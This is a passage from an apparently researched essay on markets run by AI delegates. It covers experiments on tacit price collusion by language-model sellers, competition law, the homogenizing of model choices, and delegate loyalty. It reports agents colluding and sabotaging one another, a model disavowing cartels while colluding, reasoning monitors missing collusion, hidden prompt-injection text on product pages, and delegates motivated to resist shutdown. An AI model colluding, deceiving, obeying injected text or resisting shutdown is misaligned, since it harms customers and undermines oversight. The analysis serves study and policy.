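In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar market with a DeepSeek model and changed one feature at a time. They instructed "patient" agents to value future profit, with a discount factor of 0.95, and "short-sighted" agents to maximize only the current period's profit. Each row of the table averages ten runs of up to 1,000 periods.

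| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Patient agent and trained Q-learning program | $1.51 | 2% |
| Patient agent and Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Patient agents on a larger and a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
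| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

All ten runs with two patient agents ended in stable high prices. None of the twenty runs with a Q-learning program did, nor did any of the ten runs with five sellers. The language model tried to hold its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learning program kept changing its own price and didn't respond.

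The figures for larger groups make collusion look more fragile than it was, because they compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price should fall as sellers are added. If the demand formula otherwise stayed the same, it would be about $1.31 for five sellers, and the $1.51 they charged would be about 15 percent above it. The five sellers failed to settle on a stable price, but they probably did not compete fully either.

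The effect of impatience also depends on how strongly the instructions express it. When Fish and colleagues told agents in 2025 to prefer earlier profit to later profit, the average price stayed at about $1.69. Keppo and colleagues eliminated the high prices by telling agents to ignore the future altogether, an instruction few firms would give.

How a firm sets up its agent can also affect whether prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied two sellers of identical goods, where every buyer goes to the cheaper one. Of all 28 pairings of seven ordinary learning algorithms, 25 ended close to the competitive price. Language models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period kept prices high. When the models instead received summaries of their own profits and chose a range of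 prices with probabilities for the next 25 periods, competition drove prices down. Prices could also stay above cost when language models with different set-ups competed, with one agent setting a high price and the other regularly undercutting it slightly.

In the proposed economy, buyers would have delegates too, but most of these experiments represent buyers only by a formula that lowers sales when prices rise. No buyer's delegate searches for a new seller or threatens to leave. Active buyers could make undercutting more profitable, because a price cut would attract them sooner, but they would not necessarily prevent collusion. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a market where buyers made bids and sellers made offers, and the sellers colluded much more when they could message one another.

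### When 10,000 residents set one price

Coordination among delegates can be beneficial. Anthropic had agents share a computer system with limited capacity, and without a way to coordinate they flooded it. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. In another experiment, three copies of a model had orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and began to sabotage one another. Of the 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A truce serves the principals in this case, but selling agents that are equally good at reaching truces could end a price war at their customers' expense.

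Krier describes a hard case in which 10,000 residents form a coalition and name one "non-negotiable" price for a factory's extra pollution. Like a cartel, the coalition replaces many separate prices with one, but whether it does the same harm depends mainly on whether the residents would otherwise compete.

If the factory needs every resident's consent, the residents don't compete with each other, because the factory can't replace one resident's consent with another's. Suppose the factory's gain, after covering the harm to residents, is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $12 million, and only the factory knows the figure. A coalition trying to earn as much as possible would ask for $6 million on top of the harm, and the factory would accept half the time. If each resident set a price separately with the same aim, their prices would total almost $12 million on top of the harm, and the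 factory would almost never accept, so both sides are better off with the coalition.

Suppose the factory could go to any of ten towns, and each town's residents would accept it for $1 million. If each town bargains as a group, competition among the towns pushes the price toward $1 million. If delegates from all ten towns agree to ask for $6 million, they have formed a cartel. The cartel harms the factory's owners and may also harm its workers and customers, and it protects residents from pollution no better than each town's coalition could on its own.

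A membership rule could reflect this difference. It could open a coalition to every household the smoke reaches and exclude people who offer the factory an alternative site. Openness alone isn't enough, since a cartel that includes every competing seller does more harm than one with a few members.

Disclosure is also only a partial test. Krier thinks a billionaire who wants to close a public beach for a party should have to make a public, auditable offer to everyone who would lose access. If coalitions had to publish their prices in the same way, courts and neighbours could examine them, whereas an ordinary cartel depends on secrecy. But ten towns that continually published their prices could use them to match each other's, as Anthropic's agents did on the listings board. Reporting offers to a regulator immediately and to the public only after the deal would reduce that risk.

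Even a coalition of residents within one town can ask too much, because it has the power of a monopoly even though its members are not colluding against competitors. If it asks for $6 million, half of the worthwhile deals fail, and when a deal succeeds, the residents may get far more than the pollution costs them.

### Making collusion harder

The condition for collusion suggests several ways to design markets against it. One is to make undercutting more profitable. Keppo and colleagues mention proposals for online platforms to show cheaper sellers more prominently, which would bring a seller more customers when it cuts its price. If this raised the bicycle shop's profit from undercutting from $18,000 to $28,000, the threshold would rise from 0.57 to 0.75. But a shop with a discount factor of 0.9 would still collude unless its profit from undercutting exceeded $64,000 a week.

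Buyers' delegates could make it harder for shops to collude by pooling their orders. If they bought a year's supply of bicycles in a single auction, a colluding shop could undercut its rival and secure a year of sales before the rival could retaliate. The buyers would then have to avoid becoming a cartel themselves and forcing prices below the competitive level.

A market could also hide sellers' prices from their rivals. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, prices were much lower when one seller could not see the other's. But buyers need to see prices, and a shop can easily send a delegate that poses as a buyer.

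Limits on shared pricing software address a different danger, which is that one supplier could use data from competing firms to set all their prices. In the German results, margins rose only when all the nearby stations had adopted such software, which gives some reason for concern. Keppo and colleagues also suggest that authorities encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithm, and that merger reviews consider whether a merger would give competing firms' algorithms the same objectives. Sharing a model can make agents behave alike, but giving each seller a different model may not be enough to prevent collusion. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, a larger and a smaller model colluded almost as well as two copies of the larger one.

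Developers could change the agents themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) proposes adding a penalty to the formula that Q-learning programs learn from, but its right size depends on the market. For language models, Keppo and colleagues found that telling GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion affected its behaviour. A seller has little reason to add such an instruction if colluding earns more, so someone else would have to require it and check that sellers comply.

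Collusion is difficult to check for. When Fish and her co-authors asked GPT-4 whether it would help form a cartel, it refused and called this illegal, although the same family of models had colluded in their experiments. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that reading a model's reasoning can't reliably detect collusion either. In one study it covers, even the model whose stated reasoning was most faithful to its behaviour kept prices above the competitive level.

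A better test would put agents in simulated markets where the competitive price is known. Bichler and colleagues' results imply that the test would have to cover the whole set-up, including what the agent sees and how often it changes prices, because the same model may collude in one configuration and compete in another. The agents would also have to face different kinds of rival. Passing would not guarantee good behaviour in a real market, where nobody knows the competitive price exactly.

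### Competition law without an agreement

Competition law has most difficulty with agents that watch each other's prices but never communicate, because they make no agreement. As *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains, collusion in law requires an agreement, and the algorithmic pricing cases brought in US courts up to then had involved one. In the Topkins case, for example, people selling posters on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. The minimum-price deal that Anthropic's agents negotiated would resemble this one, although a court would have to decide whether software can make an agreement for a firm that didn't know about it.

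US authorities have also acted against information sharing. Keppo and colleagues describe this as the target of the Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, a Senate bill introduced in January 2024, proposed to ban pricing algorithms that can facilitate collusion by using competitors' nonpublic data, and to create a tool for auditing pricing algorithms. The ban wouldn't have covered Fish and colleagues' experiment, because the agents used only their own results and prices that both firms could see.

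The basic prohibitions in the EU (Article 101 of its founding treaty) and the UK (the Competition Act 1998) are somewhat broader. They cover "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so authorities can act when firms knowingly coordinate without making a formal deal. But a firm is still allowed to adapt independently to prices it observes, and a delegate could learn that undercutting is unprofitable in the same way.

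Firms can't use ignorance of how their software works as a defense. In a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department warned that "'The model did it' is not compliance". This puts pressure on firms to test their agents, but it doesn't make high prices illegal where no agreement exists.

Lawmakers could instead judge algorithms by their results. *Learning to Charge More* describes a proposed statistical audit that uses the data an algorithm collects to check whether its prices are plausibly non-collusive. An audit that looks only for punishment can miss some cases, because learning algorithms can also get stuck at high prices without punishing anyone. One explanation, given by Hadfield and Koh, is that the algorithms explore too little. After a random loss at low prices, a program may stop trying them and never learn that they can be profitable.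 The firm using the program might not have intended to collude, so a fine would be hard to justify, but a regulator could reasonably order the firm to change the program.

### A central system has no rivals

A central system that set all prices would have no competitors to collude with. If it maximized aggregate welfare and had accurate data on the bicycle shops' costs, it could set prices close to those costs, however patient the shops were. It would also have data on every sale, so it could detect private arrangements more easily than a regulator monitoring separate delegates.

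A central system would lose the information about costs that competition provides. If one shop claims that a bicycle costs $300 to supply and a rival sells the same one for $250, customers can tell where to buy without inspecting either shop's accounts. If a central system asked the shops for their costs instead, it would have no independent seller's price to help it detect an exaggerated claim.

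Mistakes would also be harder to escape under a central system. A cartel's high prices attract new sellers, who can break the cartel if they are free to enter the market. Nobody could undercut a central system that set prices too high, whether by mistake or because its owner preferred profit to welfare. In the market Fish and colleagues studied, a system that maximized the two firms' combined profit would charge $1.92, more than the average of $1.79 that the two GPT-5.2 agents reached on their own.

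## Delegates that choose alike

Delegates can distort a market without trying to. If fifty companies' delegates all pick the same haulier because they run on the same model, most of the companies will have to find another, and nobody gains from the coincidence. This is an example of homogenization, which happens when different people's delegates make the same choices or mistakes because they share a model, training data or a provider. Unlike colluding sellers, homogenized delegates would make the same choices even if they knew nothing about one another, so there is no agreement for a regulator to break up.

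### From a shared model to less variety

No one tells a delegate everything about themselves, so it fills the gaps with the assumptions about people in general that are built into its model. Delegates that run on the same model make the same assumptions, so a wrong one affects everyone they represent.

Independent errors nearly cancel out in a large market, but even a weak connection between them can matter. If delegates' errors average zero and have a typical size of σ, and any two have a correlation of ρ, the average over n delegates is typically off by

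σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If 10,000 delegates each make an error of about $10, averaging reduces the error to about 10 cents, provided the errors are independent. A correlation of just 0.04 between them raises it to about $2, and adding more delegates hardly lowers it.

When delegates share a model that wrongly guesses what people want, products can disappear from the market. Suppose 60 people in a town like rye bread, and the baker needs 40 customers to keep baking it. If only 30 of them have mentioned rye and the shared model defaults to wheat for the rest, the baker stops making rye. Even the 30 people whose delegates ordered correctly can then no longer buy it.

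New products face a further difficulty, because no one wants a delegate to buy a car that is probably worse just so that other people can learn from it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) models this with two options, such as restaurants, whose quality nobody knows at first. Each customer goes to the one with the better record so far. If the better restaurant has a few bad nights early on, everyone who shares that record avoids it, and no new evidence can correct the mistake. If separate groups of customers keep their own records, some group will probably keep going there. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a society with one shared record is more likely than one with separate records to be wrong about which option is better.

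They consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to having everyone use one algorithm, but they don't think it is decisive. Large platforms already show people some uncertain options on purpose, and customers with varied tastes try different things anyway. The second safeguard is weaker if delegates don't pick up on those tastes.

### A better tool that leaves everyone worse off

Making the shared model more accurate doesn't always help. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have good reason to adopt an algorithm that is more accurate than its own judgment, yet both can end up with worse employees on average than if neither had adopted it.

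The same can happen to Ana and Ben, who are each looking for a flat. Of the three flats available, one is good and two have hidden damp. A coin toss decides whose delegate chooses first, and each delegate takes the highest flat on its list that is still free. Ana and Ben start with separate delegates that make independent mistakes. Each delegate has a 50 percent chance of ranking the good flat first, a 25 percent chance of ranking it second and a 25 percent chance of ranking it third. Ana and Ben can each switch to a popular model, for which these chances are 60, 20 and 20 percent. If both switch, they get the same list.

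| Ana's delegate | Ben's delegate | Ana gets the good flat | Ben gets the good flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Separate | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| Popular model | Separate | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Popular model | Popular model | 40% | 40% |

Whatever Ben does, Ana gains by switching, and the same is true of Ben. When both switch, each does slightly worse than before.

The loss falls on the person who chooses second. When the popular model ranks a damp flat first, the first person takes it. The second person then gets the next flat on the same faulty list, which is the good one half the time. A separate delegate would have found the good flat 62.5 percent of the time in that situation.

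With these numbers, both people switch and end up worse off only if the popular model's success rate is between about 56 and 62.5 percent. Below that range, a person whose rival has switched would do better with a separate delegate. Above it, the extra accuracy makes up for the lost independence.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, an algorithm with this effect exists no matter how accurate the firms' own judgment is. One condition is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate in each is still better on average than the second. The other is that a firm hiring second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking.

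The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the firms' own judgment and gradually improves it. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own judgment, because an independent view is worth more to it. Eventually the algorithm is accurate enough that the firm is indifferent. At that point, if both firms use the algorithm, each does only as well as it would by relying on its own judgment against a rival with the algorithm. By the second condition, it would do better still if the rival gave up the algorithm too. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, both firms strictly prefer to use it, but both would be better off if neither did.

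But the damage is usually limited. Hedden and Raghavan report that when firms can choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of the maximum possible, and usually much closer to the maximum. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in a similar hiring market.

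Hedden and Raghavan also point out that one algorithm can combine many independent judgments. In their simulations with 1,000 job candidates, firms that shared the average of everyone's estimates hired the best people. Firms with separate estimates did nearly as well, and firms that shared a single ordinary estimate did worst. This result favours a central system as long as somebody still produces the separate estimates, because if every flat-hunter relies on one model, there are no independent estimates to average.

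The paradox also arises only when people compete for the same things. Ana and Ben can't both rent the good flat, but they can both buy the same toothpaste, so a more accurate shared model would help them both choose. For mass-produced goods, the main danger of a shared model is less variety.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Ana and Ben's separate delegates made independent mistakes, but delegates from different companies may not. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, since accurate models naturally agree on correct answers. Among 71 models that answered about 14,000 questions, pairs agreed on average 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set of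 questions, the average was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent at random.

Random picking is a low standard because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people often choose them too. Comparing models with each other is more informative. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. If everyone chooses the most accurate delegate available, their delegates may therefore become more alike, even if they buy from competing firms.

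Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés for job openings, and simulated firms that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable, which any sensible firms would notice. Hedden and Raghavan add that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes which people go without a job but not how many.

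Models also give similar answers to requests that have no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured similarity by turning each answer into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, with texts of similar meaning scoring close to 1. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

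*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores exaggerate the problem, because answers to the same request will always have something in common. Even when two such answers expressed different ideas, the pair scored above 0.8 between 20 and 32 percent of the time. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But neither team collected people's answers to the same requests, so these experiments can't show whether the models are more alike than people are.

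In the critics' own data, the models' answers are still strongly concentrated. When the critics asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. The rest included dozens of less common images, and changing the instructions reliably produced more varied answers. But a delegate that buys one pair of shoes needs only one answer, and it will usually be the most common one.

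### What shopping agents pick

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of choice directly. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and asked agents to buy one for a typical person. They did this for eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, using three models that were current in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each picked it about 25 percent of the time. Some stapler brands got no sales.

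The experimenters also shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings and labels to separate the effect of each feature from the appeal of the product. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column and Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones. Claude was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as one it would choose 4.5 percent of the time in the bottom right corner, even when the product was the same. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

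People are also more likely to buy what they see first. But they change their habits gradually and at different times, while a company can change all of its delegates in a day. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference moved from the bottom row to the top row, and sales shifted substantially between products that hadn't changed.

These differences suggest that competition between AI companies preserves some variety. A larger and more recent experiment found less variety. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of brand. When asked to name a running shoe, the models usually said Nike. When asked for a recommendation and then which one they would pick, they usually said Brooks. The most common answer changed in 26 of the 42 categories, with Firefox replacing Chrome and Aldi replacing Walmart,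 for example. The models mostly switched to the same brands. On average across the categories, the leading brand received 76 percent of the answers when models were asked to name a brand, and between 60 and 69 percent when they were asked for a choice or a recommendation.

Parikh traced the change by testing open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. The choice of brand changed most when developers trained a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. In three training programmes, this stage made the models' eventual favourite 11 to 24 percentage points more likely to beat the best-known brand. Yet the training data hardly mentioned these brands. In one data set of 260,000 pairs, only three of the better answers recommended that model's favourite. This stage also changed choices unrelated to brands. When asked to choose a sauce, one model picked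 pesto 27 percent of the time before this stage and 67 percent afterward.

Parikh suspects that the taste comes from the AI models that developers use to judge which answers are better. One of the three programmes used only GPT-4o as a judge, and its model moved 8 points toward the brands that GPT-4o recommends. The evidence is modest, partly because he had to test a later version of GPT-4o than the one that judged the data. His questions were also very short and didn't describe a shopper, so they measure what models recommend without any information about the person.

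The language of a request can change the answer too. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that three models included the same established skincare brands in every top-five list when asked in English. When asked in Chinese, they listed one of those brands, EltaMD, at most 20 percent of the time.

### When prices respond

*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) notes that researchers have barely explored how such similarity affects total demand, but a simulation of freight markets gives some idea. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 delegates choose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. On the first day, up to 76 percent of the delegates chose the same carrier, and the most popular carrier was the same whether they ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

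This wasn't necessarily an error. In one of the simulated markets, a carrier combined a low price with high reliability, and a simple scoring formula also sent most shippers to one carrier. But no carrier could handle more than 70 tons a day and the average load was 16 tons, so the favourite had to turn most of its customers away.

Price changes then undid much of the concentration. A carrier with twice as much demand as it could handle raised its price by 10 percent the next day, and delegates responded by trying cheaper carriers, including new ones that had no ratings. This suggests that experiments with fixed prices overstate how long homogenization would last. The effect is much weaker for toothpaste, because a factory can usually meet extra demand without raising its price.

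Ezaki and colleagues also tested several remedies. Dividing the shippers among the three companies' models had no clear effect, nor did shuffling the lists. Showing how much capacity each carrier had left that day cut concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' gains. A market's operator can therefore help similar delegates spread out by showing them where there is room, without replacing any of the models.

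### Central values by default

Homogenization weakens the main reason for preferring delegates to a central system. Suppose none of the ten households on the van's street has ever mentioned noise to its delegate. Each delegate has to assume a value for a quiet morning, and if their shared model leads them all to assume $1, they ask for $10 in total. The carrier pays because the detour would cost it $12, and the van wakes the baby. A central system that relied on a survey made the same mistake.

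If millions of delegates run on a few models, the companies that make those models decide what delegates assume whenever people haven't said what they want. Hadfield and Koh describe how companies do this by training models to follow company-supplied principles and by adding instructions that users generally can't see. A model's tone may matter too. If a company makes its model agreeable because people like pleasant conversations, every delegate that uses it might give in too early when bargaining. In Project Swap, an agent's model affected its negotiating results more than its instructions did.

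These defaults amount to a central value specification that nobody voted on. In one respect they are worse than an openly central system, because there may be no decision to criticize. A designer who sets out to maximize aggregate welfare has to choose how much each person's losses count, and others can criticize that choice. Parikh's results suggest that nobody decided models should prefer Brooks or pesto. The defaults also lack the central design's advantage of counting outsiders' losses.

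But principals can overrule a default by telling their delegates what they want, which they can't do with a system that fixes one set of values for everybody. How much the makers decide depends on how often principals do this and how well it works.

**Personal context.** Proponents can reply that a real delegate knows its principal, unlike the agents in most of these experiments. Such context can change individual choices and still leave a common slant. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that describing a shopper's goals and constraints changed which brands six models recommended. However, *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that GPT and Gemini favoured American brands and culture across different kinds of user.

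*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' choices with people's own. In one experiment, 348 people chose films, books and podcasts from lists of 150. An agent that knew nothing about them picked much more popular items than they did. Agents with a 20-line summary of each person's ChatGPT history picked less popular items than the people themselves. The summaries prevented everyone from getting the same films, but the selections didn't necessarily match each person's tastes. People with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual selections. Only agents that had seen what the person had already chosen in the same category did noticeably better.

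In an earlier experiment with 1,000 Facebook users, personalized agents kept people more distinct from one another than generic agents did, but gave each person a narrower range of topics. For example, someone who mostly watches thrillers and sometimes a documentary might get only thrillers.

**Competing providers.** People who dislike one company's defaults can switch to another's, and Allouah and colleagues found differences between companies. But the models in Parikh's experiment largely agreed, and mixing providers made little difference in the freight market. Customers also have trouble comparing defaults because they see only what their own delegate bought. Competition will probably work better on faults that people notice, such as overpaying, than on a slight preference for certain brands.

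**Open models.** Anyone with the skill can retrain an open model, and Parikh's results indicate which stage of training to change. Few households would do this, but a consumer association or a religious community could do it for its members. They would have to choose carefully how to judge answers, since using a popular model as the judge might bring its taste back. Changing a model's instructions is much cheaper than retraining it. Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that this can make writing more varied. Allouah and colleagues found that telling agents to prioritize price made them more sensitive to it, although position still affected their choices.

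### Measuring the person against the model

An experiment could show whether personalization affects delegates' choices more than the model they share. Several hundred people would choose from the same sets of products, ideally with their own money. Delegates running on several models would then choose from those sets for each person, using the same information about that person.

The experimenters would need to compare each person's choices with those of strangers' delegates as well as those of the person's own delegate. Suppose Ana's delegate makes the same choice as Ana 60 percent of the time. If strangers' delegates running on the same model match Ana's choices 55 percent of the time, nearly all of her delegate's success comes from the model's predictions of what a typical person would choose. If they match only 25 percent of the time, the delegate's information about Ana matters much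 more.

Moving Ana's information to another model would show how much her results depend on the provider, but it wouldn't reveal an assumption that all the models share. The experimenters should therefore also count how often two people's delegates pick the same wrong product when both choose wrongly. The natural comparison is how often the two people themselves agree, which is the human baseline missing from the research on similar answers.

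Existing studies contain parts of this design. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) gives shopping agents profiles such as "The user is on a tight budget", which tests whether they follow a stated priority but not whether they understand a real person. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) comes closer. It examines when an agent may buy something without checking first. People agreed on this only slightly more than they would by chance. Results across sixteen models suggest that a few of a user's own judgments are a better guide to which purchases that user would allow than the choice of model and instructions.

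The answer for purchases will depend on how much people tell their delegates, so the experimenters should vary this from a five-minute chat to several years of records. They could then estimate how much a person must reveal before the delegate stops relying mainly on the model's defaults.

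## Whose interests a delegate serves

A delegate can know exactly what its principal wants and still serve somebody else. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, which arises when one party acts for another but has different interests and better information. For example, an estate agent on a 1.5 percent commission would gain only $150 if another month's work raised the price of a house by $10,000, so the agent may urge the owner to accept an early offer.

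*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this idea to AI. People know little about a delegate's abilities before they use it, and afterward they may be unable to tell whether it did the job well. Kolt notes that there is only limited evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but the companies that build the most advanced ones have an interest in making a profit. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) calls developers, platforms and advertisers "shadow principals" because an agent may serve their objectives as well as its user's.

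Human agents owe their principals a legal duty of loyalty. They may not profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal or use the principal's confidential information for other purposes. These duties don't bind software. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, computer programs are "at present" instruments of the people who use them. Kolt therefore uses agency law as a source of ideas for designing and regulating AI agents.

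### Where loyalty can slip

Suppose a family asks its delegate to deal with a broken washing machine. The company that built the delegate may already have influenced the result through training and default settings. If it trained the model on which conversations led to a sale, the delegate may have learned to suggest a new machine when a $60 repair would do, even if nobody intended this. The default settings may include express delivery or the company's own payment service, and the family can change these only if it notices them.

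Which shops the delegate searches also matters. Suppose nine shops sell the machine, and each sets its price independently somewhere between $400 and $500. The lowest of the nine prices averages $410. If the delegate searches only the four shops that pay its company a commission, the lowest price averages $420. The delegate can still truthfully tell the family that it chose the cheapest machine it found.

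Payments can also affect how a delegate ranks the products it finds. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect agents controlled by large platforms to favour the platform's own products and those of sellers who buy advertisements or share revenue. A shopper on a website can scroll past a sponsored result, but a delegate that completes the purchase may never show her the alternatives. Kapoor et al. add that an agent could shift its user's tastes by approving or disapproving of her choices. If the delegate remarks that $420 is rather little for a reliable machine, the family may raise its budget, which the delegate can then follow faithfully.

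Sellers can manipulate a delegate without its company's help. A product page might contain hidden text that instructs visiting agents to choose that product, a trick called prompt injection. Sellers might also exploit a model's habits, such as the preference Allouah and colleagues measured for certain positions on a page. The delegate's company gains nothing, but the family loses as much as if the seller had bribed the company.

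Some arrangements are harder to judge. Krier imagines a health insurer that offers a customer a lower premium if she lets her delegate discourage her from buying sugary food. The delegate isn't betraying her, since she agreed to this and saves money, but it is working partly for the insurer when she later wants a cake. The delegate should at least remind her of the arrangement when it steers her, and let her cancel.

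### Why the usual remedies fit AI badly

People usually keep human agents loyal by rewarding good results, monitoring their work and punishing misconduct. Kolt argues that all of these may fail with AI agents.

Commissions and bonuses motivate human agents because people want money. An AI delegate has no such motive unless its designers give it one, and a delegate that valued its own wealth would have a reason to take its principal's money. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, and a bonus wouldn't correct a delegate's misunderstanding of a warranty.

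A delegate is difficult to monitor because it may make thousands of decisions faster than anyone can read them. Checking them all would also use up the time the delegate was supposed to save. Other AI systems could do the checking, but they can fail in the same ways.

Fines, prison and disgrace don't deter software. A principal can shut a delegate down, but doing so harms a principal who has come to depend on it. Designing delegates to value their own freedom would make the threat of shutdown more effective, but it would also give them a reason to resist it.

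These arguments are much weaker for the companies behind the delegates, which do care about money and reputation. Kolt wants the law to divide liability among the people and companies that design, operate and use AI agents. If a company had to repay customers whenever its delegate secretly favoured a paying seller, it would have a reason to prevent this.

Somebody would still have to detect the favouritism, which is easier with software than with people because, as Kolt points out, AI agents can automatically keep detailed records of what they do. A list of every shop the delegate searched, every offer it found and every payment its company received would quickly expose the favouritism in the washing machine example. A delegate's own explanation would be weaker evidence, because researchers don't yet have a reliable way to check whether a model accurately reports what it knows. Kolt also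 suggests that the law could presume disloyalty until an agent shows how its actions served the user. With good records, an auditor could test that presumption without relying on the delegate's account.

### Agents that answer only to users

Kapoor and colleagues want to change who controls the delegate. They contrast "platform agents", which act for the company that runs a marketplace, with "agent advocates", which represent only the user, as a lawyer represents a client. Real agents can fall anywhere between the two, but Kapoor and colleagues expect most to end up closer to platform agents, because platforms already have the users, data and money, and can buy promising rivals.

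An advocate could run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, which would give the user control over its data and actions. Kapoor and colleagues think this will require capable open models, since a small company that builds on a large company's model is vulnerable to changes in the large company's strategy. They also want governments to provide affordable computing power, and common standards so that agents from different companies can deal with one another. Competition authorities would stop platforms from blocking advocates, and independent clearinghouses would check transactions for fraud and collusion.

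They acknowledge that researchers are far from being able to ensure that an agent is loyal, that companies building advocates need revenue and might later turn them into platform agents, and that many people may prefer the convenience of a platform's agent. Running a model at home doesn't remove the preferences it learned in training, so even a family that controls its own delegate might get a biased recommendation. But running it at home would make it much harder for a company to sell placement or change the delegate's priorities without the family knowing.

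### Whether competition removes disloyal delegates

Krier expects competition to be the main thing that keeps delegates loyal to their users. He argues that as switching costs approach zero, "parasitic agents get quickly identified and abandoned". He also admits that the hardest part is designing a delegate that serves its user and producing evidence that it does. This is a large concession, because users can't abandon a disloyal delegate until they identify it.

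*How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a user who is happy with the price her agent got but can't tell whether it was the best offer or whether the agent had a reason to promote sponsored products. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with weaker delegates didn't notice their disadvantage. Weakness and disloyalty are different faults, but either can leave the principal with a slightly worse deal and no sign that anything went wrong.

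Experience may not help a family much in recognizing a disloyal delegate. Suppose a disloyal delegate pays 3 percent more than a loyal one on average, while timing and luck make prices vary by about 20 percent. A family would need roughly 360 purchases with each delegate to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. At one purchase a week, that would take about seven years per delegate. An independent tester could find the difference much sooner by giving both delegates the same shopping list at the same time, which would remove most of the variation. Krier's argument is more convincing if customers can rely on such tests.

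Competition can reward disloyalty when customers can't see the losses it causes them. Suppose one delegate is loyal and costs $10 a month, while another is free but steers its users toward sponsors, which costs them $15 a month in higher prices. Customers see the fee but not the higher prices, so they will probably choose the free delegate.

Switching may also be harder than Krier expects. He is right that a delegate, unlike a social network, stays useful when a person's friends use a different one. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent becomes more useful as it learns about its user over the years. Suppose a family's current delegate costs them $50 a year in worse deals, and a new one would cost them $150 before it learned as much about them. Switching would take three years to pay off. A right to move one's data to another provider would lower the cost of switching.

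### Which shops let delegates in

Even a loyal delegate can't compare shops that refuse to deal with it. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that much will depend on whether agents operate within one platform or across many. On a single closed platform, the owner decides which sellers' agents a user's delegate can reach, just as an app store's owner decides which apps to offer. The owner can keep out fraudsters, publish ratings and insure users against mistakes. It can also charge sellers for access, and users may never hear of a seller that refuses to pay.

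In an open system, any delegate can approach any seller's agent, as any browser can open any website. Sellers could more easily avoid a platform's fees, but companies would have to agree on technical standards and on ways to find sellers and check who they are. Paid placement would still be possible, because if most delegates find sellers through the same directory, its owner can sell the top positions.

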